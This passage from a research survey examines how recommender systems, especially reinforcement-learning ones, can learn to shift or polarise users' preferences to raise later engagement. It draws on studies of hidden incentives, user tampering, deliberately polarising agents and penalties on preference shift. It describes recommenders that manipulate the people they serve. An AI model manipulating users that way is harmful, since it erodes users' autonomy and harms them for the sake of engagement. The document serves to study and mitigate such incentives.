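A weak penalty has no effect. At γ = 0.6 the platform does best by showing a mildly favourable user the most hostile content available, because the user ends up on the other side of neutral, but slightly closer to it. A recommender that improves in small steps might not find this strategy, because if it starts with a position above 0.05, it moves to 1 and stays there.

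Penalising deviation works better in this example. With a penalty of 2(x − 0.2)², where 0.2 is the user's opinion without recommendations, the platform shows 0.5, the user settles at 0.35 and the click rate is 59 per cent. The platform does not push the user to the other side at any strength of this penalty. However, nobody observes what a user would have thought without the recommender. A polarisation penalty avoids that problem, but someone must decide which opinion counts as neutral.

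### Using less central information

The best policy for a network generally uses every user's opinion to choose each recommendation. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, design controllers that use only some of those opinions. Their example has three topics and 20 users, divided into three blocks in a row. Recommendations to users in each end block do not depend on current opinions in the other end block. The problem is well posed by a wide margin, since the engagement weight is 0.6 and the limit for their chosen penalties is about 2.9.

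The restricted controllers bring opinions to the same final values as the fully informed one and differ only in how opinions reach those values. Mariano and Frasca chose this to make the controllers comparable. They calculate the final values in a separate step, which can also be split into smaller problems. Those problems must, however, share information across all three blocks, including the two at the ends.

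Structured control may therefore help privacy and make a large system easier to run. It does little to protect users from influence, because the platform still has the same objective and the users end up with the same opinions.

### Random diversity and the case against it

As in the single-user model, random recommendations weaken the closed loop but reduce engagement. If the averaging recommender with five moderates and a radical replaces a quarter of its items with random ones from the whole scale, the moderates settle at about 0.48 instead of 0.43. Their shift from 0.7 is about a fifth smaller, but the total mismatch more than doubles. The trade-off is poor, although a recommender such as Chandrasekaran and colleagues' needs a little randomness anyway to learn.

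A more fundamental objection arises if opposing views repel people. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) simulates 200 people with opinions between −1 and 1. They divide their attention between people nearby and a feed of ten accounts. An opinion in the feed attracts them if it is less than 0.3 from their own, has no effect between 0.3 and 0.9, and repels them beyond that.

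He compares three feeds. One favours opinions similar to the user's, one ignores opinions, and one favours controversial opinions, meaning those about 0.8 away from the user's. If people are only ever attracted to other opinions, the neutral feed reduces fragmentation and the similarity feed preserves echo chambers. If people can also be repelled, the ranking reverses. After 80 time units with 60 per cent of attention on the feed, the variance of opinions, which cannot exceed 1, is 0.98 under the neutral feed, 0.89 under the controversy feed and 0.66 under the similarity feed.

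A simple equation explains most of this. Once the population has split into two equal blocs at y and −y, they separate at the speed

$$y'=2\lambda\eta\,p(y)\,y,$$

where λ is the share of attention on the feed, η is the strength of repulsion, and p(y) is the share of the feed that comes from the other bloc. In Araújo's simulations λ = 0.6 and η = 0.4, and the blocs start to separate from about ±0.6. The neutral feed has p = 0.5 and drives them to the extremes in about 2 time units. The similarity feed starts with p = 0.008 and would need about 850. The controversy feed starts with p = 0.998 and separates them twice as fast as the neutral feed at first. It slows down as they move beyond the distance it favours, and would need about 800 time units to reach the extremes.

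The similarity feed therefore only delays radicalisation in this equation, and the whole result depends on repulsion, which Araújo calls contested. Some studies of how friendship networks change over time support repulsion, but controlled laboratory experiments have found little sign of it. Adding random content for diversity helps if people move towards opposing views, but does harm if enough of them move away. A cautious platform could draw its random items only from positions fairly close to the user's own, but this would offer less diversity and require a good estimate of each user's opinion.

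### Who chooses the weights

The platform sets the weights in all these designs, and neither users nor anyone else affected by the resulting opinions has a say in them. Mariano and Frasca describe the weights in their conference paper as encoding the platform's normative choices about engagement, polarisation, stable preferences and diversity.

A company has reasons not to adopt strong penalties. In the single-user example, a polarisation penalty with γ = 2 cut the click rate from 80 to 51 per cent, and a deviation penalty of the same strength cut it to 59 per cent. The company would bear that loss, while most of the benefit of a less polarised population would go to others. A competitor without the penalties could also attract its users. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' simulations suggest that the loss can be much smaller. If so, a company might accept it for the sake of its reputation. The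 company would still have to estimate its users' opinions and choose a neutral point on every contested issue, and many companies would prefer not to do either openly.

Platforms have their own reason to keep the problem well posed, because otherwise the recommender's best policy is unstable or does not exist. But this protects users only from the worst outcomes. In the one-user example, an engagement weight of 2.5 satisfies the condition for well-posedness and still moves the user from 0.5 to 0.69.

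### From twenty users to millions

Most of these results come from networks of between one and 20 users, and some change in a very large population. For example, with one radical among N users, the averaging recommender brings the moderates to 0.035/(0.05 + 0.19/N), which is 0.43 for six users, 0.67 for a hundred and almost 0.7 for a million. But if radicals make up a sixth of the population, the result is 0.43 at any size. A mean-field model captures this correctly because it uses population shares.

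Mariano and Frasca's ten-user example becomes no harder to solve as the population grows. Everyone influences everyone else equally, so for any number of users the problem splits into one small set of equations for the average opinion and another for individuals' deviations from it. Their condition on the engagement weights is more likely to fail in a large population, because one user with an unusually high weight can violate it, and a million users with varied weights may well include such a person. A mean-field model would leave that user out, because it represents only groups that make up a fixed share of the population.

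Chandrasekaran and colleagues' recommender estimates the effect of every recommendation on every user, which requires a trillion estimates for a million users. A large platform would have to estimate effects between groups instead, and would lose some of the detail that makes the design socially aware.

In Araújo's main simulations, a few accounts are far more influential than the rest, and the variance of influence is infinite. The strongest accounts therefore dominate the feed however large the population is, and the feed's effect stays random instead of averaging out. His inverted ranking does not depend on this, since it also appeared when all accounts had equal influence and in simulations with up to 1,600 people.

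## A recommender that learns that changing users pays

Most of the controllers described so far start from equations for how people respond. A reinforcement learning system doesn't need these equations. It tries out recommendations, records the reward that follows, and comes to favour those that led to more reward. If changing users raises the reward, the system can learn to change them, even though nobody asked it to and nothing in the software represents an opinion.

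### Why a longer horizon matters

In a hypothetical example, a news app shows a user one item today and one tomorrow. The user clicks on a balanced report with probability 0.6 and on an alarming one with probability 0.4. The balanced report has no lasting effect. The alarming one leaves the user worried, and a worried user clicks on a follow-up story tomorrow with probability 0.9.

| Item shown today | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
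|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Alarming | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

An app that counts only the next click shows the balanced report, but counting tomorrow's click as well makes it show the alarming one. If the app multiplies tomorrow's click by a discount factor γ, the alarming report scores higher when 0.4 + 0.9γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ, or γ > 2/3. If the worry lasts, the advantage grows with the number of days counted. Over ten days, starting with the alarming report brings 8.5 clicks, compared with 6 for the balanced one.

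Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, can find this out by trial and error. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s, and after each step it adjusts that estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and η is the size of the adjustment. In the example, s only has to record what the app has already shown. After enough users, the estimate for tomorrow's follow-up settles near 0.9. With γ = 1, the estimate for showing the alarming report today then settles near 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3.

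The same numbers could describe a first guitar lesson that few people click on but makes them keen to learn. The reward is identical, so it can't be used to distinguish manipulation from a new interest the user is glad to have.

### An incentive that training can hide

In 2020 many recommenders were still short-sighted, and it was unclear whether this kept them safe. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied self-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender can cause this shift by changing what users like or which users stay.

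An incentive is called present if some behaviour would improve the algorithm's performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, and pursued if the learner does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. Changing the training method can later reveal it, even if the performance measure stays the same.

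Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for this. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. The learner passes if it predicts zero even though predicting more than 0.5 for the first number removes all variation from the second in the next round. If both numbers have variance 1, predicting zero gives an expected total squared error of 2 per round, while always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number cuts it to about 1.25.

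The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the total discounted reward whenever the discount factor γ is above 1/2. The researchers set γ to 0, which should make the agent defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means the agent gives up reward now to improve its later circumstances.

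Ordinary short-sighted training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the loop replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own training stayed short-sighted, but large populations often failed, especially when the intervals were short. A learner that happens to improve its own future conditions scores well at the next comparison, and the loop copies it.

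This failure can also occur without an outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 ended up cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only after the researchers had chosen its starting state and first memory to make this possible. The agent usually repeats its last action, so most of its rewards come from cooperating twice in a row, which earns 0, or defecting twice in a row, which earns −1/2. It therefore attributes to its present action a reward that the previous action produced.

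Short-sighted training is still a useful safeguard, since both failures needed special conditions. But it removes only the incentive to change people and does not stop a recommender from changing them as a side effect. The click-counting recommender in the single-user model optimized only for the next click and still moved the user's opinion.

### The news simulation and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and a small neural network chooses the top article. The user's interest in the article's topic then rises relative to other topics. The loyalty of the user's type changes in proportion to its interest in the article, and more loyal types visit more often.

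The researchers ran 20 learners in each of 20 trials, with and without an outer loop that selected for accurate click predictions every ten steps. With the loop, accuracy improved faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type usually made up the whole audience. Learners with the loop produced larger shifts than equally accurate learners without it, but only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit the incentive.

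This simulation assumes that users change, so the finding is the additional change under the outer loop. That finding depends on loyalty changing faster than interests and on a fairly even mix of users at the start.

Losing users can raise a recommender's average click rate. Suppose half the audience clicks on 80 per cent of recommendations and the other half on 40 per cent, for an average of 60 per cent. If half of the second group leaves, the average rises to 67 per cent, although nobody gets better recommendations. If the users who left are counted as not clicking, the average falls to 50 per cent.

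As a remedy, the researchers proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. If there are more learners than steps between comparisons, the loop compares the learners before any of them returns to a copy it has changed. In the two small tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The worst exception was a population of ten learners compared at every step, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent.

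In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shifts caused by the outer loop. The copies start with the same users, but each learner changes its users in different ways, so a learner trained on one audience may be wrong for the next. Context swapping works best when learners barely change their environments, which is when it is least needed.

### Polarising users in order to please them later

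In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first presented in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) asked whether a recommender that plans ahead would learn to change users' political preferences. They began with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through the things they affect, to its reward. One path runs from a recommendation to recorded clicks to reward, as the designers intend. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's hidden interests, then to later clicks and reward.

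By their definition, user tampering is "learnable" if such a path through the user's interests exists and influencing those interests raises the expected reward. A recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Such a world is easy to simulate, but no platform can observe it. The definition is broader than manipulation because it also covers the guitar lesson.

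The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trains on five kinds of user, from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing items and 10 per cent of the rest. When users on either side see an item from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's items rises by a random factor, up to a maximum of 0.75.

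If we assume this factor is always 1.1, showing the strong-left user one right-wing item loses 0.3 expected clicks but adds 0.04 expected clicks to each later left-wing item. It therefore increases total expected clicks as long as at least eight recommendations remain after it. Seven right-wing items followed by 23 left-wing ones yield about 18 expected clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing items.

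The Q-learning policy found a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist items. It then showed mainly right-wing items, although few got clicks, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing items. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whose preferences could not change in this simulation, mostly got what they already liked. The strategy also carried over to four kinds of user that were not included in training.

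A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first third of its recommendations and then repeating whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training can produce tampering even when other policies earn similar rewards. However, about a third of the simpler recommender's random items came from the opposing side, so it accidentally polarised users too. A policy that never showed such items would have been a better comparison.

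The result also depends on the assumption, shared with Araújo's model, that opposing content makes people more partisan. The researchers based this on field evidence from social media, but it is contested.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most existing remedies for reward tampering, where a system interferes with how its reward is calculated, do not transfer to recommenders. A recommender changes the user, while its reward rule, such as one point per click, stays fixed. Several remedies also require that whatever might be tampered with has no effect on what the system observes next. For a recommender, this would mean that users' interests have no effect on their clicks, so the recommender could learn nothing useful from the clicks.

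One remedy that might transfer is for the platform to model a user's interests at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. But someone who later became interested in politics on their own would still get a feed based on their old interests. To avoid this, the platform would need to know how preferences would have changed without the recommender, which is also the main difficulty in penalising preference shifts.

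### When someone wants the users changed

An operator can also train a recommender to manipulate people on purpose. Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, did this in a simulation by changing only which clicks count. Opinions in the simulation run from −1 to 1. Nearby content attracts users, and very distant content repels them. Users who dislike too many recommendations leave.

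He trained an ordinary agent that earned a point for any click, a polarising agent that earned points only for clicks on far-left or far-right items, and a depolarising agent that earned them only for items near the centre. He tested them on 1,000 simulated users, alongside random recommendations and a simple rule that explored first and then repeated the most successful category:

| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
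|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple rule | 61% | 20% |
| Ordinary agent | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising agent | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarising agent | 51% | 23% |

The polarising agent first showed moderate users content close to their own views. This raised their engagement, which made them easier to influence in the simulation. The agent then showed them extreme content. Most users ended near −0.8 or 0.8, but close to half of the centrists left.

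Sparr regards the weaker results of both manipulative agents as a strong argument against deploying them. That holds for a company interested only in engagement. But the polarising agent's click rate was just one percentage point lower than the ordinary agent's, and its retention three points lower. An owner with a political aim might accept that loss.

Deliberate manipulation of this kind is easier for an auditor to find than unintended tampering, because the reward function assigns different rewards to extreme and moderate clicks. With unintended tampering, every click gets the same reward, so the auditor would have to examine what the policy does.

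Outsiders who do not control the platform's reward function can still train their own accounts. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* trains two accounts that steer eight simulated users towards a target within 20 steps, with starting opinions taken from Yelp ratings. The recommender connects accounts with similar opinions and applies the same rule to these two, so they can reach users only if their opinions stay close enough to the users' own.

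Reinforcement learning brought the users to an average distance of 0.09 or 0.11 from the target, depending on how the recommender measured similarity. An evolutionary algorithm, which varies whole plans at random and keeps the better ones, reached 0.14 and 0.16 in less than a tenth of the iterations. Both methods use every user's exact opinion, which a real outsider would not have. The test also had only eight users, so it is weak evidence about a population of millions.

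### From an incentive to a deployed system

Three claims need separate evidence: an incentive to change users exists, a learner finds it, and deployed systems act on it. The diagrams and the two-day example support the first claim wherever changing people raises later engagement. The simulations show that learners can find the incentive when the effect is strong and the environment is simple. Neither is evidence about what deployed systems do, and evidence from live recommenders since 2025 only partly answers that question.

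Recent designs optimise for more than the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a way to move existing recommenders from supervised to reinforcement learning and reports better results within a session, a series of interactions close together in time. This improvement could come from less repetitive recommendations, without any change in what people like. The framework also optimises for satisfaction within a single session, so its training does little to reward changing users in ways that only improve results in later sessions.

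Other designs optimize for longer-term outcomes. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) aims to increase the long-run value of interactions between users and authors. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) discusses a design for audio recommendations that combines the chance of a brief first listen with a forecast of how strong the user's listening habit will become. Since forming a habit changes the user, that change is part of the design's objective.

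In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) chose rewards at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, by studying what people did before they became more active. Of those who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4 per cent became active on at least three days in each of the next two. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth were among the best predictors of this change. Light browsing across many categories was associated with a lower chance of it, after adjusting for how much each person saw.

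The company now uses such rewards in its home feed, related items, search and notifications, and they increased engagement and retention in live tests. One of them rewards use-case adoption, where people take up uses beyond their established interests. Wang and colleagues also found that longer sessions come before quicker returns, but they describe this part of their evidence as observational, not causal.

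Their method also makes short-sighted training a weaker safeguard. It works with ordinary supervised models, because engineers can add the downstream reward to what the model learns to predict. A model that ranks one item at a time can favour items based on what users do later, even with no discount factor in its code. An auditor would therefore have to check the training labels as well as the algorithm.

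Product testing can also act as an outer loop. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test of two versions of Pinterest's related-items feed, with about 12 million users in each group. The new version raised clicks on revisited content by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent and the number of active users by about 0.1 per cent. A company that repeatedly keeps the version with better retention may select one that changes its users, even if nobody trained it to. This selection is probably much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, since a company compares far fewer versions. Moving users between versions every day would resemble context swapping, but the company could no longer measure each version's effect on retention.

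*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which lasting effects arose without any such selection. A platform ran a temporary campaign with a social purpose, which changed what people engaged with. The recommender learned from this change, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The experiment shows that a recommender on a real platform can learn from changes in its users. But the campaign caused the initial change, so the result is not evidence of a recommender that changed people in order to earn more later.

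Engagement and retention figures cannot prove that a recommender is tampering with users' preferences, because better matching raises them too. A stronger test would randomly assign some users to a short-sighted version of the recommender and compare how individuals' preferences change in the two groups.

### Does a large population average the effect out?

A large population makes small effects easier to learn. In the two-day example, the alarming report gains 0.1 clicks per user. If the app shows each report to 100 users, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so the gain is hard to tell from chance. With a million users for each report, the standard error falls to 0.0009, and even a gain of three clicks per thousand users becomes detectable. The platform can therefore learn that changing users increases clicks, even if each person changes too little to notice.

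Averaging can hide the incentive if people react in opposite ways. Suppose the alarming report gains 0.1 clicks per user in one half of the users and loses 0.1 per user in the other half. A recommender that treats everyone alike finds no average gain, however many users it has. If it can identify a user's group correctly 80 per cent of the time and shows the report only to users it places in the first group, it gains an average of 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 clicks from each of them.

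Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to do something similar. Training it on a mixture of left-wing, right-wing and centrist users did not cancel the tampering, because the policy could use the first few clicks to choose its strategy. However, its effects on left-wing and right-wing users would partly cancel in the population's average opinion.

Through social influence, changing one user can also make their friends click more. The recommender is rewarded for those extra clicks only if its reward counts clicks across the whole platform, rather than just that user's. Live tests can also miss part of the effect if some of those friends are in the comparison group.

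Averaging therefore protects people only if the recommender cannot tell them apart. A platform could limit how much of each user's history the policy receives, but the recommender needs that history to match recommendations to each person's interests.

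## Estimating and penalising preference shifts before deployment

To tell whether its recommender changes people's preferences, a platform needs to know how those preferences would have developed otherwise. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating such changes before a new recommendation policy goes live. The platform would learn from old records how preferences change, then simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under the new policy. It would compare the result with changes it considers safe and train the recommender with a penalty on the difference.

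### Learning how preferences change

A platform records which items it offered each user and which one the user chose, but not the preferences behind the choice. To infer these preferences, the researchers assume a choice model in which the probability that a user chooses an item rises exponentially with how well it matches the user's current preferences.

A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from their history. The choice model uses this estimate to predict the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit users' actual choices. With this approach, nobody has to write an equation for how preferences change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts it with the more common approach of borrowing such equations from existing models of opinion.

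To test a new policy, the simulation has the policy recommend a list of items, draws the user's choice from the network's prediction, adds the list and the choice to the user's history, and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences. Earlier recommendations may already have changed users' preferences, so a second network estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The simulation can then start from these initial preferences and estimate how they would have developed if the new policy had been in place from the first day.

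A new policy can put users in situations that no earlier policy produced, so the records should come from many different policies. Different preferences can also lead to the same choices, and collecting more data of the same kind will not distinguish them.

### Scoring a shift

The researchers do not try to define harmful changes. They list a few "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be very harmful, and measure how far a policy departs from them. Let $u_t^{\pi}$ be a user's preferences at step t under policy π, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences after a safe shift, and $x_t$ the item the user chooses under π. Engagement is the product of preferences and item, and the distance is

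$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t\cdot u_t^{\pi}-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

It compares how much users value the items they chose with how much they would have valued the same items after a safe shift.

In an invented example, preferences are pairs of numbers for cooking and politics. A user starts at (0.7, 0.4), and the new policy leads to a political item at both steps:

| Step | Preferences under the new policy | Preferences after a safe shift | Difference for politics |
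|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.4 |

The distance is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Measured against the initial preferences, it would be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which includes change that would have happened anyway.

The formula misses some changes. By step 2 the user has lost more interest in cooking than they would have under the safe shift, but this doesn't count because the user chose politics. If the user had chosen a cooking item at step 2, that step would have contributed 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the total would have been −0.1. A true distance can't be negative, so D is better understood as the extra engagement gained by changing the user.

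The training objective is the sum of three scores for the chosen items: their value under the user's actual preferences, under the initial preferences and under the preferences that follow a safe shift. With equal weights, maximising this sum is equivalent to maximising engagement minus one third of each of the two distances. In the example, the political policy scores 1.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 3.1. If a policy that leads to cooking items keeps preferences on the safe path, it scores 1.3 + 1.4 + 1.3 = 4.0. A recommender trained only on engagement would choose politics, since 1.4 is more than 1.3, but one trained with the penalties would choose cooking.

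### What the simulation found

Testing the method required knowing the true preferences, so the users, items and records were all artificial. The users followed rules adapted from a theory by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. They adopt tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy, while still giving some weight to their present ones. A feed full of one topic therefore makes it convenient to like that topic.

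Preferences were directions on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences moved to around 80 or 270 degrees made less random choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers built this in so that a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences.

The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. On new histories, it predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of preference change, even when its choice model was somewhat wrong. A worse choice model also made its predictions of choices worse, which is useful because a real platform can check predictions against users' choices but not against their preferences. The network also predicted fairly well how preferences would change under a random recommender, which was not in its training data.

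The researchers then compared short-sighted recommenders with ones that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead, each with and without the penalty. These are the average totals over 1,000 runs, with small rounding differences in the last column:

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
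| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Measured by the sum, the unpenalised reinforcement learning policy was 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted policy, which was 40 per cent worse than the penalised reinforcement learning policy. Planning ahead without a penalty produced the most engagement and drove users' preferences to one part of the circle. Short-sighted training affected preferences in the same way, but more weakly.

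The penalised policy's lead is less impressive than it looks, because training maximised the same sum that the researchers used to judge it. Its engagement was 30 per cent lower than the unpenalised version's. The researchers call this loss slight, but a company might disagree. The short-sighted recommender did better with the penalty on every measure, including engagement, but the researchers describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

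The penalised policy's items also suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their actual ones (5.28), so the policy was still catering to tastes that had partly changed.

A platform would have to train and evaluate its recommender on the learned model instead of the true rules. Here that worked well for the penalised policy, which had a true score of 15.52 and an estimated score of 15.15. The unpenalised policy had a true score of only 3.36, but its estimated score was 7.17. The learned model ranked the two policies correctly, but a platform relying on it would have seriously underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one.

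Studies have tested parts of this procedure on real data. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) presents a model that learned to track changes in readers' choices from a large set of books, but could check its estimates only against those choices. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates what Netflix's recommenders would have done, and how much engagement would have followed, without a particular title or model decision. Netflix already uses this framework, so counterfactual estimates are practical on a large service. However, Netflix can record engagement but not preferences.

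### Is a random feed a natural baseline?

The simplest definition of safety is that users' preferences do not shift at all. Carroll and colleagues call this a very crude proposal, since people often change for good reasons. A recommender trained only to keep preferences close to their initial state would act to prevent these changes too.

Their second baseline is meant to allow for natural change. Ideally, it would describe how people's preferences would develop if they could take in all available content and fully controlled the process. No such people exist, so the researchers instead use a recommender that picks items at random.

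A random feed still reflects the choices of whoever fills the catalogue, even though the recommender no longer chooses what users see. In the model of Lanzetti et al., a user with moderate anchoring who sees a random feed ends up at one third of their starting opinion plus two thirds of the feed's average position. A user who starts at 0 would "naturally" move to 0.2 if the catalogue's average position is 0.3, and to 0.4 if it is 0.6. A platform could therefore make extreme preferences look natural by paying the creators of extreme content.

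A random feed is also not what people would have without a recommender. They might search, follow friends' links or read a newspaper, and each alternative would change their preferences differently. Even with an agreed baseline, the penalty treats welcome and unwelcome departures from it alike. A random feed would rarely show anyone a guitar lesson, so the penalty counts against a recommender that helps a user discover a love of the guitar.

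### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but its execution lacking. In their view, causal analysis can show that a recommender changed someone but not whether the person welcomes the change. For that, the system must learn the person's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they liked exercise or didn't enjoy a particular film.

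People have views about their present tastes, the tastes they would like to have, and what should be allowed to change them, and all three are relevant here. For example, someone may dislike mushrooms but want to enjoy them. A recommender that helped them do so would satisfy this meta-preference, while one that always avoided mushrooms might leave them with a taste they don't want. They might still object if the system changed their taste without asking.

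Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before showing content that is likely to change a user, much as film classifications warn viewers. A system could also show users the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct mistakes. Asking for consent would require a forecast of each item's effect, so the platform would still need a model like that of Carroll and colleagues, but it would have a better way to use it.

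Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that, under their proposal, a recommender that must respect meta-preferences could act to change those too, and they say nobody knows how easy this would be. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than other preferences, but deeper attitudes can also change quickly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgement that persisted for 14 days. A platform should therefore record meta-preferences before the recommender has had much time to influence them, and treat later changes with some suspicion.

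Asking also takes up users' time. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, a person's own guess at how much they would like a film predicted their later rating better than all the system's signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter. But most requests for a guess went unanswered, and people probably find it easier to predict whether they will like a film than to say what they want to become.

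In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) gives a philosophical reason to ask anyway. He argues that systems trained on behaviour frustrate second-order desires (desires about what to desire) because behaviour reveals little about them. But he thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves by making them question who they are. He therefore favours recommenders that users can control and that explain their suggestions over ones that avoid all influence.

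### When the person who judges can change

Meta-preferences do not settle whose judgement counts if the person changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem using a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a fixed reward function. In the dynamic version, the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change θ.

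In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. The first exposure has a reward of −100 but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, after which each exposure has a reward of 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The paper also proves a more general result for two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed person gives a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever could, a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to cause the change.

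They compare eight objectives, including the baselines of the 2022 paper:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any influence the person comes to endorse |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
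| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Rules out improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later | Allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
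| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Judging by initial preferences can even push people away from those preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he is.

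ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the researchers' own proposal. It accepts a policy π only if every reachable version of the person expects at least as much reward from it as from a system that does nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta .$$

It picks an accepted policy for which no other accepted policy would make one version of the person better off without making another worse off. This protects Bob, whose original self objects. But the original self can veto a policy over any objection, however small. Someone who has never played the guitar and values a lesson at −1 would veto it, even if the lesson would turn them into an enthusiast who values it at 20.

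The numbers alone are not enough to determine which veto is right. The researchers point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. This supports Ashton and Franklin's argument, and Carroll and colleagues concede that their 2024 model cannot directly represent what people think of being changed. Ashton, Franklin and Carroll later co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues that some changes in values leave a person no better informed than before, so more information would not settle the choice between the old values and the new.

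A more recent reply is that no one can avoid influence and that the aim should be to govern it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They propose an influence budget instead. At each step, they measure the gap between the preferences expected under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

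The sum of these gaps must stay within a budget, and no single gap may exceed a maximum. The maximum is described as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, so a policy could still open the whole permitted gap in one step.

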